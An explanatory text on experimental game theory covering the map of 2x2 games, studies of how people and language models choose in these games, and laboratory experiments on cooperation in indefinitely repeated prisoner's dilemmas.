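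These are the 144 games in David Robinson and David Goforth's *The Topology of the 2x2 Games* (2005). Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer counted 78 in 1966 because they also treated two games as the same if they differed only by swapping the players. Twelve of the 144 games are symmetric, so swapping the players leaves them unchanged. The other 132 form 66 pairs, which gives 12 + 66 = 78.

Robinson and Goforth arranged the games so that neighbours differ by one swap, which reverses two adjacent outcomes in one player's ranking. Five swaps lead from the prisoner's dilemma to a game in which Ann and the stranger rank all four outcomes the same way. Ann's rank comes first in each cell.

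| Swap | Both cooperate | Only Ann cooperates | Only Ann defects | Both defect | What selfish players should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prisoner's dilemma) | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both defect |
| Ann's 3 and 4 | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | The stranger defects, so Ann does too |
| The stranger's 3 and 4 (stag hunt) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Each does the same as the other |
| Ann's 1 and 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | Ann cooperates, so the stranger does too |
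| The stranger's 1 and 2 (harmony game) | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | Both cooperate |
| Ann's 2 and 3 (no conflict) | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Both cooperate |

The asymmetric steps help us study beliefs. After the first swap, Ann no longer gains by defecting on a cooperator, but the stranger still does. If Ann now starts to cooperate, she either expects him not to maximise his own payoff or cares about his payoff.

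The stag hunt and every game after it are common-interest games, because both players rank mutual cooperation first. But in the harmony game they still disagree about the middle two outcomes, since each would rather be the only defector than the only cooperator. The last swap removes this disagreement. If the points equal the ranks, both players always earn the same, so an envious player can't earn more than the other player by defecting.

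Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026), in *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, had each participant play all 78 games, with payoffs of 1 to 4. They used the links between neighbouring games to group games with similar behaviour, and grouped the games in the same way by the choices that various theories predict.

### When a change in payoffs makes the game harder

Two neighbouring games may also differ in how hard they are to think through. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) studied this with a much larger set of games. They used the 144 types as a guide to generate 1,208 payoff tables with whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50, excluding games whose only equilibria require players to randomise. They counted each table once from each player's side, since the two players can face different problems,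 which gave 2,416 games. Online, 4,673 people each played 20 games, with a new partner every time and no feedback, for a total of 93,460 choices.

The researchers scored theories on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the data. Nash equilibrium reached only 24%. A model with a simpler kind of player reached 82%. This player dislikes risk, expects the other player to choose at random, and usually but not always picks the better reply. The probability of choosing action A over action B is

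p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × [EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is an action's expected utility and η measures how reliably the player picks the better action. At η = 0, the choice is random. When the researchers let neural networks set η, the player's depth of reasoning and the player's beliefs about the other's reliability separately for each game, the score rose to 97%.

People respond to their payoffs more reliably in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the games' complexity, which they measured with an index built from features such as the number of reasoning steps needed to find the equilibrium, the difficulty of the trade-offs, and the size and variance of the payoffs. In a follow-up with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the index, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

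Payoff sweeps are difficult to interpret because raising T increases the temptation to defect but may also make the game harder. A selfish player who made no mistakes would never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, so confusion can only increase a selfish player's cooperation.

However, the complexity index also includes the inequality between the players' payoffs, and the 82% model contains no welfare weight. In that model, someone who gives up points for fairness looks like someone who often picks the worse action by mistake. Someone torn between points and fairness might also be slow and uncertain. The index may therefore partly measure concern about the other player's payoff.

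The success of the 82% model is compatible with the Barcelona results, where none of the groups played as if their partners chose at random, because a model can predict an average without describing anyone in it. For example, in the snowdrift game with T = 12 and S = 7, cooperating and defecting earn the same on average against a random partner, so the model (leaving risk aversion aside) predicts 50% cooperation. An equal mix of optimists, who would all defect, and pessimists, who would all cooperate, would also produce 50%.

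### Language models across the map

The first tests of language models on all 144 games measured whether they could find game theory's answer. In Wang, Feng and colleagues' *TMGBench* (2024), a model reads the payoffs and has to name the equilibrium outcomes, if there are any. It gets credit only if its list is exactly right. GPT-4o scored 52% when it answered directly and 80% when it reasoned step by step before answering. Among later reasoning models, o3-mini scored 93%, and Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored about 99%.

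Naming a game's equilibrium tests competence. A model that correctly names mutual defection as the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma might still cooperate when it plays one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations have become alike in competitive rationality but not in how much they cooperate, so competence and cooperation can vary separately.

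Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), had GPT-4 and four other models actually play. They paired the models in 1,224 games of ten rounds each, from six families. The score was the number of points a model earned as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 had the highest score in every family:

| Family | What marks it | GPT-4's score |
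|---|---|---|
| Win–win | Both players can get their best outcome | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both players have reason to defect, to their joint loss | 0.87 |
| Unfair | The outcome favours one player | 0.84 |
| Cyclic | One player always wants to switch | 0.81 |
| Biased | The players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes | 0.80 |
| Second-best | Neither player gets their best outcome | 0.76 |

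A player can score highly in the prisoner's dilemma family by defecting, so a high score is not evidence of cooperation. In one version, with T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0, GPT-4 played a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later one, earning 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 points and the program 82, for a joint total of 154 instead of 100.

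That looks like competent selfishness, but other results don't quite fit. A strategic player would change its behaviour in the last round and when the chance of another round varied, but GPT-4 did not. It also became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

In Battle of the Sexes, a biased game, two players want to choose the same activity but each prefers a different one. They can share the benefit by taking turns. When Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated, GPT-4 chose its preferred activity every time, so the two coordinated in only half the rounds. This lost GPT-4 points, although its play in the prisoner's dilemma alone would have suggested that it was good at pursuing its own interest. It did recognise the pattern, since it predicted the program's moves correctly from round five. It began to alternate when the prompt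 asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This prompt also helped GPT-4 coordinate with human partners in a further experiment with 195 participants.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open-weight models on the Barcelona games. Across the 121 games, Llama-3.1-8B's cooperation rates correlated at 0.89 with people's, and Qwen2.5-7B's correlated at 0.93 with the equilibrium predictions. Mistral-7B behaved most like an optimist.

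These patterns depended heavily on the procedure. Llama's choices were almost random when it had to answer with a single letter, and most like people's when the researchers asked for guided reasoning and had a second model discard illogical answers. The researchers also found that models often defected in harmony games to beat the other player, so they told the models that only their own points counted. This instruction may correct a misreading of the task, but it also suppresses the competitive aim that distinguishes the envious type. Even with it, Llama cooperated most where S was at least as high as T. The human average mixes five types, so a model that matches it need not resemble any particular person.

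*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) covers all 144 games. It tests Qwen2.5-72B before and after instruction training, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. It defines a "canonical" action for each game, which is the dominant action if there is one and otherwise usually the equilibrium action. The models chose this action between 71% and 89% of the time. These rates don't measure how cooperative the models are, because the canonical action is defection in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation in a harmony game.

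The researchers also gave the models instructions before the games. Telling them to maximise only their own payoff, assuming the other player chooses at random, shifted their choices by an average of 9 percentage points. Telling them to avoid unequal payoffs shifted their choices by 64 points. This suggests that the models already played much like selfish players. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all 96 games in which the selfish rule picks out one action, while the second covers only 17 games, chosen because the fair action differs from the canonical one.

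Two models can make the same choices across the whole map through different processes. The base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen agreed in 96% of cases. In both, the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether the payoffs favoured the canonical action. This internal signal helped predict the instruction-trained version's choices even after accounting for the payoffs, but it did not do so for the base version.

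### Same ranking, different stakes

A map based on payoff rankings puts every symmetric prisoner's dilemma in the same position. Yet the students in Gächter and colleagues' study cooperated far more when P was £0.20 than when it was £8, although the payoffs were ranked in the same order. Cardinal indices such as g and ℓ can distinguish such games because they use the payoff amounts.

Tests that use the ranks as points contain only one version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its g and ℓ are both 1, and a player cooperates only if their α is at least 0.5, whatever they expect the other player to do. Someone with α = 0.4 would therefore defect in this game but cooperate in Gächter and colleagues' game G1, where the thresholds are 0.24 and 0.28.

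Using ranks instead of payoffs can also obscure what a purely selfish player should do. Consider two stag hunts with R = 10 and P = 5, where the first has T = 9 and S = 0 and the second has T = 6 and S = 4. Against a partner who chooses at random, cooperating earns an average of 5 in the first game and defecting earns 7. In the second, cooperating earns 7 and defecting earns 5.5. With ranks as points, the two games become identical, and cooperating and defecting each earn 2.5. When Ferraz and colleagues converted 832 of Zhu and colleagues' games into ranks, only 279 kept the same prediction for a selfish player facing a random partner.

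The S–T plane preserves payoff amounts, but the Barcelona grid covers only a small range of them. Neither g nor ℓ exceeds 1 in that grid, whereas g reached 3 and ℓ reached 3.6 in Gächter and colleagues' games.

The borders between games can also be misleading. With S = 2, raising T from 9 to 11 turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises by only two points. Raising T from 11 to 15 makes the temptation five times as large, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. An optimist would switch to defection when T rises from 9 to 11. Someone with α = 0.4 who expects cooperation would still cooperate at T = 11, where the threshold is 0.125, and defect at T = 15, where it is 0.625.

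## Putting a chance of meeting again into an experiment

An experimenter can change the incentive to cooperate without touching the payoff table, by changing the chance that the players will meet again. In the laboratory, a die or a computer decides after each round whether the supergame continues, which it does with probability δ. Ann plays round one for certain, round two with probability δ, round three with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is

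1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1 / (1 − δ).

| δ | Expected rounds | Chance of only one round | Chance of more than ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 1/0.25 = 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 10% | 35% |

The chance of another round is the same after every round. At δ = 0.75, Ann can expect three more rounds on average, whether she has just finished round one or round twenty. Players never know which round will be the last, so they can't reason backward from it to rule out cooperation in earlier rounds. If Ann wants to earn as much as possible on average, she should weight later money by her chance of reaching it. At the start, a dollar in round three is worth 0.75² ≈ 56 cents to her.

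### Small effects in the first experiments

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978, using a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 0.5. First-round cooperation was 19% at δ = 0.105, 30% at δ = 0.5 and 36% at δ = 0.895. This increase of 17 percentage points was rather modest, given that the expected length rose from 1.1 rounds to 9.5. Their 1983 follow-up, *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, used the same three values of δ with twelve payoff tables. As δ increased, first-round cooperation rose from 18% to 37%, then fell to 29%.

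In both experiments the opponent was an experimenter following a fixed strategy. Participants in 1978 knew their opponent was programmed, but not how. Those in 1983 thought they were playing other people. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) also objects that neither experiment paid people in proportion to their points, which in effect made the game constant-sum. In 1978 the best player won a prize. Andreoni's participants contributed much less when their pay depended only on their rank, so a prize like this could have reduced cooperation at every δ.

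### A future, or just more rounds?

Raising δ also makes the game longer, and people might cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is the last. To separate the two effects, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games whose fixed length matched the random games' expected length. 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played for money, and no two met in more than one supergame. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round. In the other half, the students knew the number of rounds in advance. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each round, in the fourth and later supergames of each condition.

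| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one round (die sessions) | 9 | – | – | – |
| Always one round (fixed sessions) | 10 | – | – | – |
| Random, δ = 0.5 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Two rounds, known | 13 | 7 | – | – |
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Four rounds, known | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

People with δ = 0.75 and people with four known rounds expect to play equally long, but in round one, 46% of people with δ = 0.75 cooperated, compared with 35% of those with four known rounds. By round four the gap had grown to 24 percentage points, and those who knew it was the last round cooperated about as rarely as people in one-shot games. Overestimating the length of the random games can't explain the gap, because when Dal Bó asked people in an additional experiment to estimate that length, 93% gave the correct number or a lower one.

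Much of the extra cooperation was probably strategic, because someone who cooperates out of kindness or habit has no obvious reason to care whether the game ends on a die roll or after a set number of rounds. But some of it may not have been, since a student who likes to match a cooperative partner will also cooperate more if an uncertain ending leads selfish partners to cooperate. Economics students cooperated less than others in the one-shot and fixed-length games, but not significantly less in the randomly ended ones. One would expect differences in kindness or understanding to show in the first two kinds of game, where cooperating should not have raised a player's earnings.

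The order of the conditions also mattered. At δ = 0.5, 15% cooperated in sessions that had started with one-shot games, compared with 38% in sessions that had started with δ = 0.75. A sweep that always raises δ could therefore give quite a different curve from one that always lowers it.

Later comparisons of random and known endings have given mixed results. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a public goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which contributions were not consistently higher under a random ending, although they fell more between the first and last rounds when the ending was known.

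### The effect of δ grows with practice

Roth and Murnighan's participants played only one supergame in each condition. To see what difference this made, Dal Bó and Fréchette used their pooled data to estimate how people with more practice would have behaved at the 1978 payoffs. The table gives first-round cooperation in percent.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
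| Observed in 1978 | 19 | 30 | 36 | +17 |
| Fitted, first supergame | 49 | 55 | 62 | +14 |
| Fitted, seventh supergame | 30 | 49 | 69 | +39 |
| Fitted, fifteenth supergame | 20 | 50 | 81 | +61 |

In their first supergame, people in the newer experiments barely responded to δ either. They cooperated more than the 1978 participants at every δ, which Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute to the 1978 study's programmed opponent and prize. With practice, cooperation fell where the game would probably end at once and rose where it would probably continue. People can't simply have become nicer or nastier, since either change would have moved all three columns in the same direction. They seem to have learned which choice earned more, or how others were likely to respond.

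An experimenter who wanted to measure cooperative disposition and saw only first supergames would find about half of people cooperating even at δ = 0.105, and might take this for goodwill. By the fifteenth supergame, cooperation at that δ has fallen by more than half. The estimates for the fifteenth supergame are less certain, because only 1,030 of the 2,415 participants played that many, and not every combination of payoffs and δ is still represented.

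### The lengths people happen to get

Two groups with the same δ can play supergames of very different lengths. At δ = 0.9, one group's first few supergames might last two or three rounds each and another's fifteen or twenty. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, found that players respond to the lengths they experience as well as to the stated probability.

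The researchers took the 103 sessions in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data in which δ, the chance of another round, was above zero. They counted a session as having a long start if more than two thirds of the supergames in its first third reached at least the median length for their δ. After a long start, 46% of people cooperated in the first rounds of the remaining supergames, compared with 32% after a short one, a relative increase of 44% from luck alone. Supergame lengths in the first third of a session affected cooperation at the end at least as much as lengths in the middle third did. As a check, the researchers tested whether the length of the last supergames predicted cooperation in the earliest ones, and it did not.

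Mengel and colleagues also fitted a learning model in which players judge a strategy by what it would have earned in past supergames. They can base this on the actual length of each supergame, the expected length, or a mixture of the two. The best fit weighted the actual length at 0.43 and the expected length at 0.57.

Experimenters usually draw one sequence of lengths for a whole session, so luck can distort a comparison between conditions. Bigoni and colleagues (2015) had found more cooperation when a game lasted exactly 20 seconds than when it ended at random after 20 seconds on average. In their random sessions, 81% of the early games had been shorter than the median. Mengel and colleagues repeated the experiment with different lengths:

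| Ending | Average cooperation (%) | Gap to the fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20 seconds | 54.0 | – |
| Random, original lengths | 39.6 | 14.5 |
| Random, separate draws for each match | 47.4 | 6.6 |
| Random, original lengths inverted (short becomes long) | 50.9 | 3.1 |

Only the gap with the original lengths was statistically significant. The public goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues had a similar problem. In groups of four with a return of 0.3, contributions averaged 15% with a known ending. With a random ending, they averaged 10% when the early games happened to be short and 28% when they were long.

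Using the same game lengths in every condition is a common precaution, but it removes the bias only if luck affects all conditions equally. It would also defeat the purpose of a sweep over δ, because higher values are supposed to produce longer games. Drawing many different sequences, ideally a separate one for each pair, is safer.

### Other ways to build the same δ

With a plain random ending, raising δ also gives people more rounds to play and more chances to react to each other, but fewer supergames per hour to learn from. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared this method with three others that loosen the link between δ and the number of rounds. They kept δ at 0.75 and assigned each of 192 participants to one of the four methods.

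- In the block method, people play four rounds before learning whether the game has already ended. If it ended in round two, rounds three and four don't count. If it is still going, another block of four begins.
- With shrinking payoffs and a random ending, everyone plays four rounds for certain, but all payoffs fall by a quarter each round. After that the payoffs stop shrinking, and each further round happens with probability 0.75.
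- With shrinking payoffs and a final choice, the first four rounds are the same. In the fifth and last, each player chooses between always defecting and Grim, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. They receive what these strategies would have earned from then on.

The first two methods should give a risk-neutral player the same incentives as a plain random ending. The last should too, if Grim and constant defection adequately cover what people would have done later. The payoffs were T = 48, R = 40, P = 20 and S = 12 for twelve supergames. Fréchette and Yuksel then lowered R to 24 for another six, which made lasting mutual cooperation unprofitable at this δ.

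| Method | Expected rounds played | First-round cooperation, R = 40 (%) | First-round cooperation, R = 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random ending | 4 | 75 | 20 |
| Blocks of four | 5.9 (4 of them paid) | 61 | 18 |
| Shrinking payoffs, random ending | 7 | 53 | 25 |
| Shrinking payoffs, final choice | 5 | 68 | 18 |

An experimenter using any of the four methods would find that lowering R reduces cooperation, but the level of cooperation before the change would depend on the method. Each method changes something besides δ. With blocks, people make decisions that may not count and don't learn right away that the game is over. Cooperation also rose slightly at the start of each new block, though this effect faded with practice. With shrinking payoffs, early rounds are worth more money than later ones, and people always play at least four rounds.

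With that guarantee, first-round cooperation was 22 percentage points lower than with the plain random ending, and Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that the share of people who always defected rose from 14% to 26%. A longer game evidently doesn't produce more cooperation by itself, although the shrinking payoffs may also have had an effect.

The final choice was the worst substitute for a chance of meeting again. Under the other methods, people were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round five if both players had cooperated in round one than if only their partner had defected. With the final choice, the difference was 3 points by the last few supergames. Players no longer used the fifth round to reward or punish each other, so the first four rounds became much like a game with a known end, and cooperation fell.

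Each method had only three sessions, so some of these differences may not be robust. *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory* (2021) compared three ways of giving a simulated monetary economy an indefinite horizon and reported similar behaviour in all three.

### A partner known never to forgive

Someone who defects at a high δ may understand the incentives but doubt that their partner will cooperate. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this doubt by replacing the partner with a computer program that plays Grim. Participants read how the program worked and had to pass a quiz. Before every choice, the screen showed them what the program was about to do. A program has no use for money, so kindness and fairness should matter much less than they do between people, which leaves participants with mostly a calculation.

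The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15. Always cooperating earns an expected

75 + 75δ + 75δ² + … = 75 / (1 − δ).

Defecting from the start earns 120 once and 30 in every later round, or

120 + 30δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is better when 75 > 120 − 90δ, or δ > 0.5. Because δ is the same every round, a player who does better by cooperating in round one should never stop. A player who has defected should never return to cooperating, since the program will defect from then on and cooperating with it earns 15 instead of 30.

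Duffy and colleagues tested 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, over video calls in 2020, and 149 online workers. Each played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ. Four of the six values were below 0.5, so the best policy was to cooperate in 8 supergames and defect in the other 16. In 2025 another 101 students played in person with mostly higher values of δ, so the best policy was to cooperate in 16 supergames. The last three columns of the table give first-round cooperation in percent.

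| δ | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns | Students, 2020 | Online workers | Students, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 | 123 | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 140 | over 50 | over 50 | nearly 50 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 190 | 76 | 74 | – |
| 0.85 | 500 | 290 | – | – | 78 |

People clearly responded to δ, but they made errors in both directions. Around a quarter defected at δ = 0.7, and 22% did at 0.85, where defecting lost them an average of 210 points. Only 2 of the 100 students, 1 of the 149 online workers and 3 of the 101 students in 2025 made the best choice every time. Of the 2025 students, 86% would have earned more by always cooperating, regardless of δ.

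#### Mistakes that look like motives

More than half of the participants in each group cooperated at least once after they had defected in the same supergame. Between 24% and 34%, depending on the group, did this in at least three of the 13 supergames that lasted long enough. This could achieve nothing against the program, though with a human partner it would look like an apology or an attempt to rebuild trust. Some people may have been checking that the program worked as described, but that would hardly explain doing it repeatedly.

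Most participants also had at least one supergame in which they cooperated at first and then defected until the end. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", because some people seemed to be guessing which round would be the last. One student in 2025 cooperated for five rounds at δ = 0.85, where the expected length is 6.7 rounds, and then defected. The game lasted 15 rounds, so the student earned 765 points instead of 1,125. Unlike cooperation after defection, end-timing became more common with practice. Defection straight after mutual cooperation may often be a deliberate gamble, though other researchers have treated it as a slip.

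#### How much bias towards cooperation is left?

On average, the 2020 students cooperated in about 11.5 of the 24 first rounds and the online workers in about 12.5. The best number was 8, and tossing a coin would have produced 12. Under the best policy, the 2025 students would have cooperated in 89% of all their decisions, but they cooperated in fewer than 60%. Much of the apparent bias towards cooperation in the first two groups may therefore be noise, which moves cooperation rates towards 50% whether the optimum is higher or lower.

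Two findings suggest that noise isn't the full explanation. At δ = 0.4, more than half of both 2020 groups cooperated, and random error alone shouldn't make the wrong choice more common than the right one. People were also biased toward cooperation before they started. After Duffy and colleagues showed them the values of δ and asked how often they would cooperate in first rounds, the students predicted 61% on average and the online workers 67%, while the best answer was 33%. Risk aversion can't explain this, because cautious players should prefer the certain gain from defecting now.

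Duffy and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of inattention. A person starts with a sense of how well cooperation usually pays outside the laboratory, and then tries to work out how well it pays in this game:

estimated advantage = λ × calculated advantage + (1 − λ) × usual advantage.

The calculation contains random error. The larger this error tends to be, the smaller λ is, and the more the person relies on habit.

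As a rough measure of this, participants took a seven-question Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People with higher scores earned more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting. They did not cooperate more or less overall, but they responded more to δ. Among online workers, going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.7 raised cooperation by an estimated 63 percentage points for those with more than four correct answers and by 33 points for the rest. For the 2020 students, the figures were 73 and 62. Among low scorers, people who described themselves as patient cooperated more, although this was only marginally significant for the online workers. High scorers showed no such link. Self-reported altruism didn't predict cooperation in either 2020 group, as expected if the program removed most social motives.

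Doubt about the partner still seems to matter a lot in ordinary experiments. Using Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates, Duffy and colleagues calculate that cooperation between inexperienced people would rise only from 46% at δ = 0.1 to 56% at δ = 0.7, and from 16% to 63% after 25 supergames. The 2020 students facing the program went from 10% to 76%, a larger increase than the one calculated even for experienced people playing each other.

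The 10% cooperation rate at δ = 0.1 is a useful baseline for error, because the game is almost one-shot and these students were playing with a program. Dal Bó's students, once they had some practice, cooperated with real people at about the same rate in one-shot games. The payoffs and participants differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but a 10% cooperation rate in a one-shot game is only weak evidence of kindness.

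## When repeated games produce cooperation

Someone who plays against a program known to follow Grim only has to work out whether cooperating earns more than defecting. When two people play each other, each must also guess what the other will do. Economists call this strategic uncertainty, and they often simplify it by assuming that each player chooses between just two strategies, Grim and Always Defect.

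### Three conditions from two strategies

The table shows Ann's expected earnings over a whole supergame, with payoffs normalised so that mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0.

| Ann's strategy | The stranger plays Grim | The stranger plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

If both players play Grim, they cooperate in every round, for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. In the other three cases, both defect from the second round on and earn nothing more.

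If Ann is sure that the stranger plays Grim, she does at least as well with Grim when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which means δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Two Grim players are then in equilibrium, since neither gains by switching strategies. Below this threshold, selfish players can't sustain mutual cooperation with any strategy, because none punishes a defection more harshly than Grim. Above it, they still might not cooperate, because two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every δ.

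This threshold doesn't contain ℓ, because someone who is sure of meeting a cooperator needn't worry about being exploited. If Ann instead thinks that the stranger is equally likely to play either strategy, Grim is at least as good when

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round. Payoffs are scaled so that each player gets 1 per round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −ℓ. Suppose a player believes the other is equally likely to always defect or to play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. Playing grim trigger then has at least as high an expected payoff as always defecting if ½ × 1/(1 − δ) − ½ × ℓ ≥ ½ × (1 + g), which means δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

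Cooperation is then risk dominant, which always takes a higher δ than equilibrium does.

Of course, Ann may not think that the chances are equal. If she thinks that the stranger plays Grim with probability p, she is indifferent between the two strategies when

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g).

Solving for p gives the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect:

SizeBAD = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

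Ann should always defect if she thinks the probability that the stranger will play Grim is below sizeBAD. SizeBAD is 0.5 at the risk-dominance threshold and falls as δ rises. Researchers set it to 1 when cooperation is not an equilibrium, because no belief about the stranger would then make Grim worthwhile.

Two games can both have T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and δ = 0.75 and differ only in the payoff for mutual cooperation.

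| | R = 40 | R = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0.67 | 2.57 |
| ℓ | 0.87 | 1.86 |
| δ needed for equilibrium | 0.67/1.67 = 0.40 | 2.57/3.57 = 0.72 |
| δ needed for risk dominance | 1.54/2.54 = 0.61 | 4.43/5.43 = 0.82 |
| SizeBAD at δ = 0.75 | 0.2175/0.80 = 0.27 | 0.465/0.5725 = 0.81 |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in both games but risk dominant only in the first. Ann should try Grim if she thinks the chance of meeting another Grim player is above 27% in the first game, or above 81% in the second. When Dal Bó and Fréchette ran these two games, they estimated that 11% of people always defected in the first and 66% in the second.

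Real players have more than two strategies to choose from, but replacing Grim with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, leaves all three conditions unchanged. Tit-for-tat earns the same as Grim against Grim, against Always Defect and against itself. In estimates that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected from 17 treatments, these three strategies together accounted for most of those people used in 15. Unconditional cooperation was rare, at 8% or less in every treatment but one. It reached 24% in a game with δ = 0.875 and g = ℓ = 0.33, where players gave up little by cooperating and the game was likely to continue after each round.

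### How well the conditions predict behaviour

The pooled data described earlier contain 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of g, ℓ and δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette sorted these combinations by whether each condition held. The table gives first-round cooperation in percent.

| Supergame | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not risk dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
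| Seventh | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| Fifteenth | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Both conditions matter, and they matter more once people have some practice. But even when cooperation is an equilibrium, about half of experienced players defect in the first round, and the rate varies widely between games. Cooperation is an equilibrium in all 14 treatments with δ = 0.75, yet first-round cooperation in the seventh supergame ranged from 0% to 76%. One of the least cooperative of these treatments had g = 1 and ℓ = 8. Its equilibrium threshold is only δ = 0.5, but a player who cooperates with a defector loses eight times what a round of mutual cooperation is worth, and SizeBAD is 0.80.

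Risk dominance depends on ℓ, but it doesn't distinguish games that barely pass the threshold from games that pass it easily. At δ = 0.875, cooperation is risk dominant both when g = ℓ = 0.33 and when g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5. In the seventh supergame, 86% cooperated in the first game and about a third in the second. SizeBAD is 0.05 in the first and 0.35 in the second, so cooperating in the second requires far more confidence in the partner.

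SizeBAD predicts best where cooperation is risk dominant. In the fifteenth supergame, an increase of 0.1 in SizeBAD went with a fall in cooperation of about 11 percentage points in those treatments. In the other treatments, the fall was about 3 points and not statistically significant. One plausible reason is that few people are likely to be more than 50% confident that a stranger will cooperate, so it matters little whether the required confidence is 60% or 80%. However, the difference between the two slopes is not significant. The data also can't show that SizeBAD is better than a simpler index, the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold. The two have a correlation of −0.92 across the treatments, and Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer SizeBAD mainly on theoretical grounds.

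People also seem to revise their beliefs as the measure assumes. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new partner, usually a different person, if their last partner had opened that way. Two groups that start with beliefs close to SizeBAD could therefore end up far apart because of a few early encounters.

### Games with a known last round

The same calculation works for a game whose length H is known in advance. Two Grim players now earn H instead of 1/(1 − δ), so

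SizeBAD = ℓ / (H − 1 − g + ℓ).

With g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, this is 1.86/2.29 = 0.81 for four rounds and 1.86/6.29 = 0.30 for eight. Grim is not an equilibrium in such a game, because a selfish player gains by defecting in the last round. The number therefore measures only how confident a player must be to try cooperating, not whether cooperation can last.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants. Cooperation was higher in longer games, which make mutual cooperation worth more while leaving the loss from one failed attempt unchanged. The usual explanation is instead that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. SizeBAD helped to predict first-round cooperation even after the researchers accounted for the number of rounds. In a new experiment, two treatments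 with different lengths but the same SizeBAD had similar first-round cooperation throughout. Longer games therefore seem to increase cooperation largely by making it more valuable.

Some researchers had found that cooperation in these games broke down earlier as players gained experience, while others found that it lasted longer. Embrey and colleagues explain the disagreement with two kinds of learning. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating up to some round as long as the other player does and then defecting until the end, which reduces early defections. They then gradually move the threshold earlier, because a player earns more by defecting just before the other does. Whether cooperation appears to grow or shrink depends on which process is faster. Average cooperation rose with experience when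 games had more than eight rounds and fell when they had fewer. In simulations based on the players' estimated learning, cooperation kept declining but could remain substantial for a very long time.

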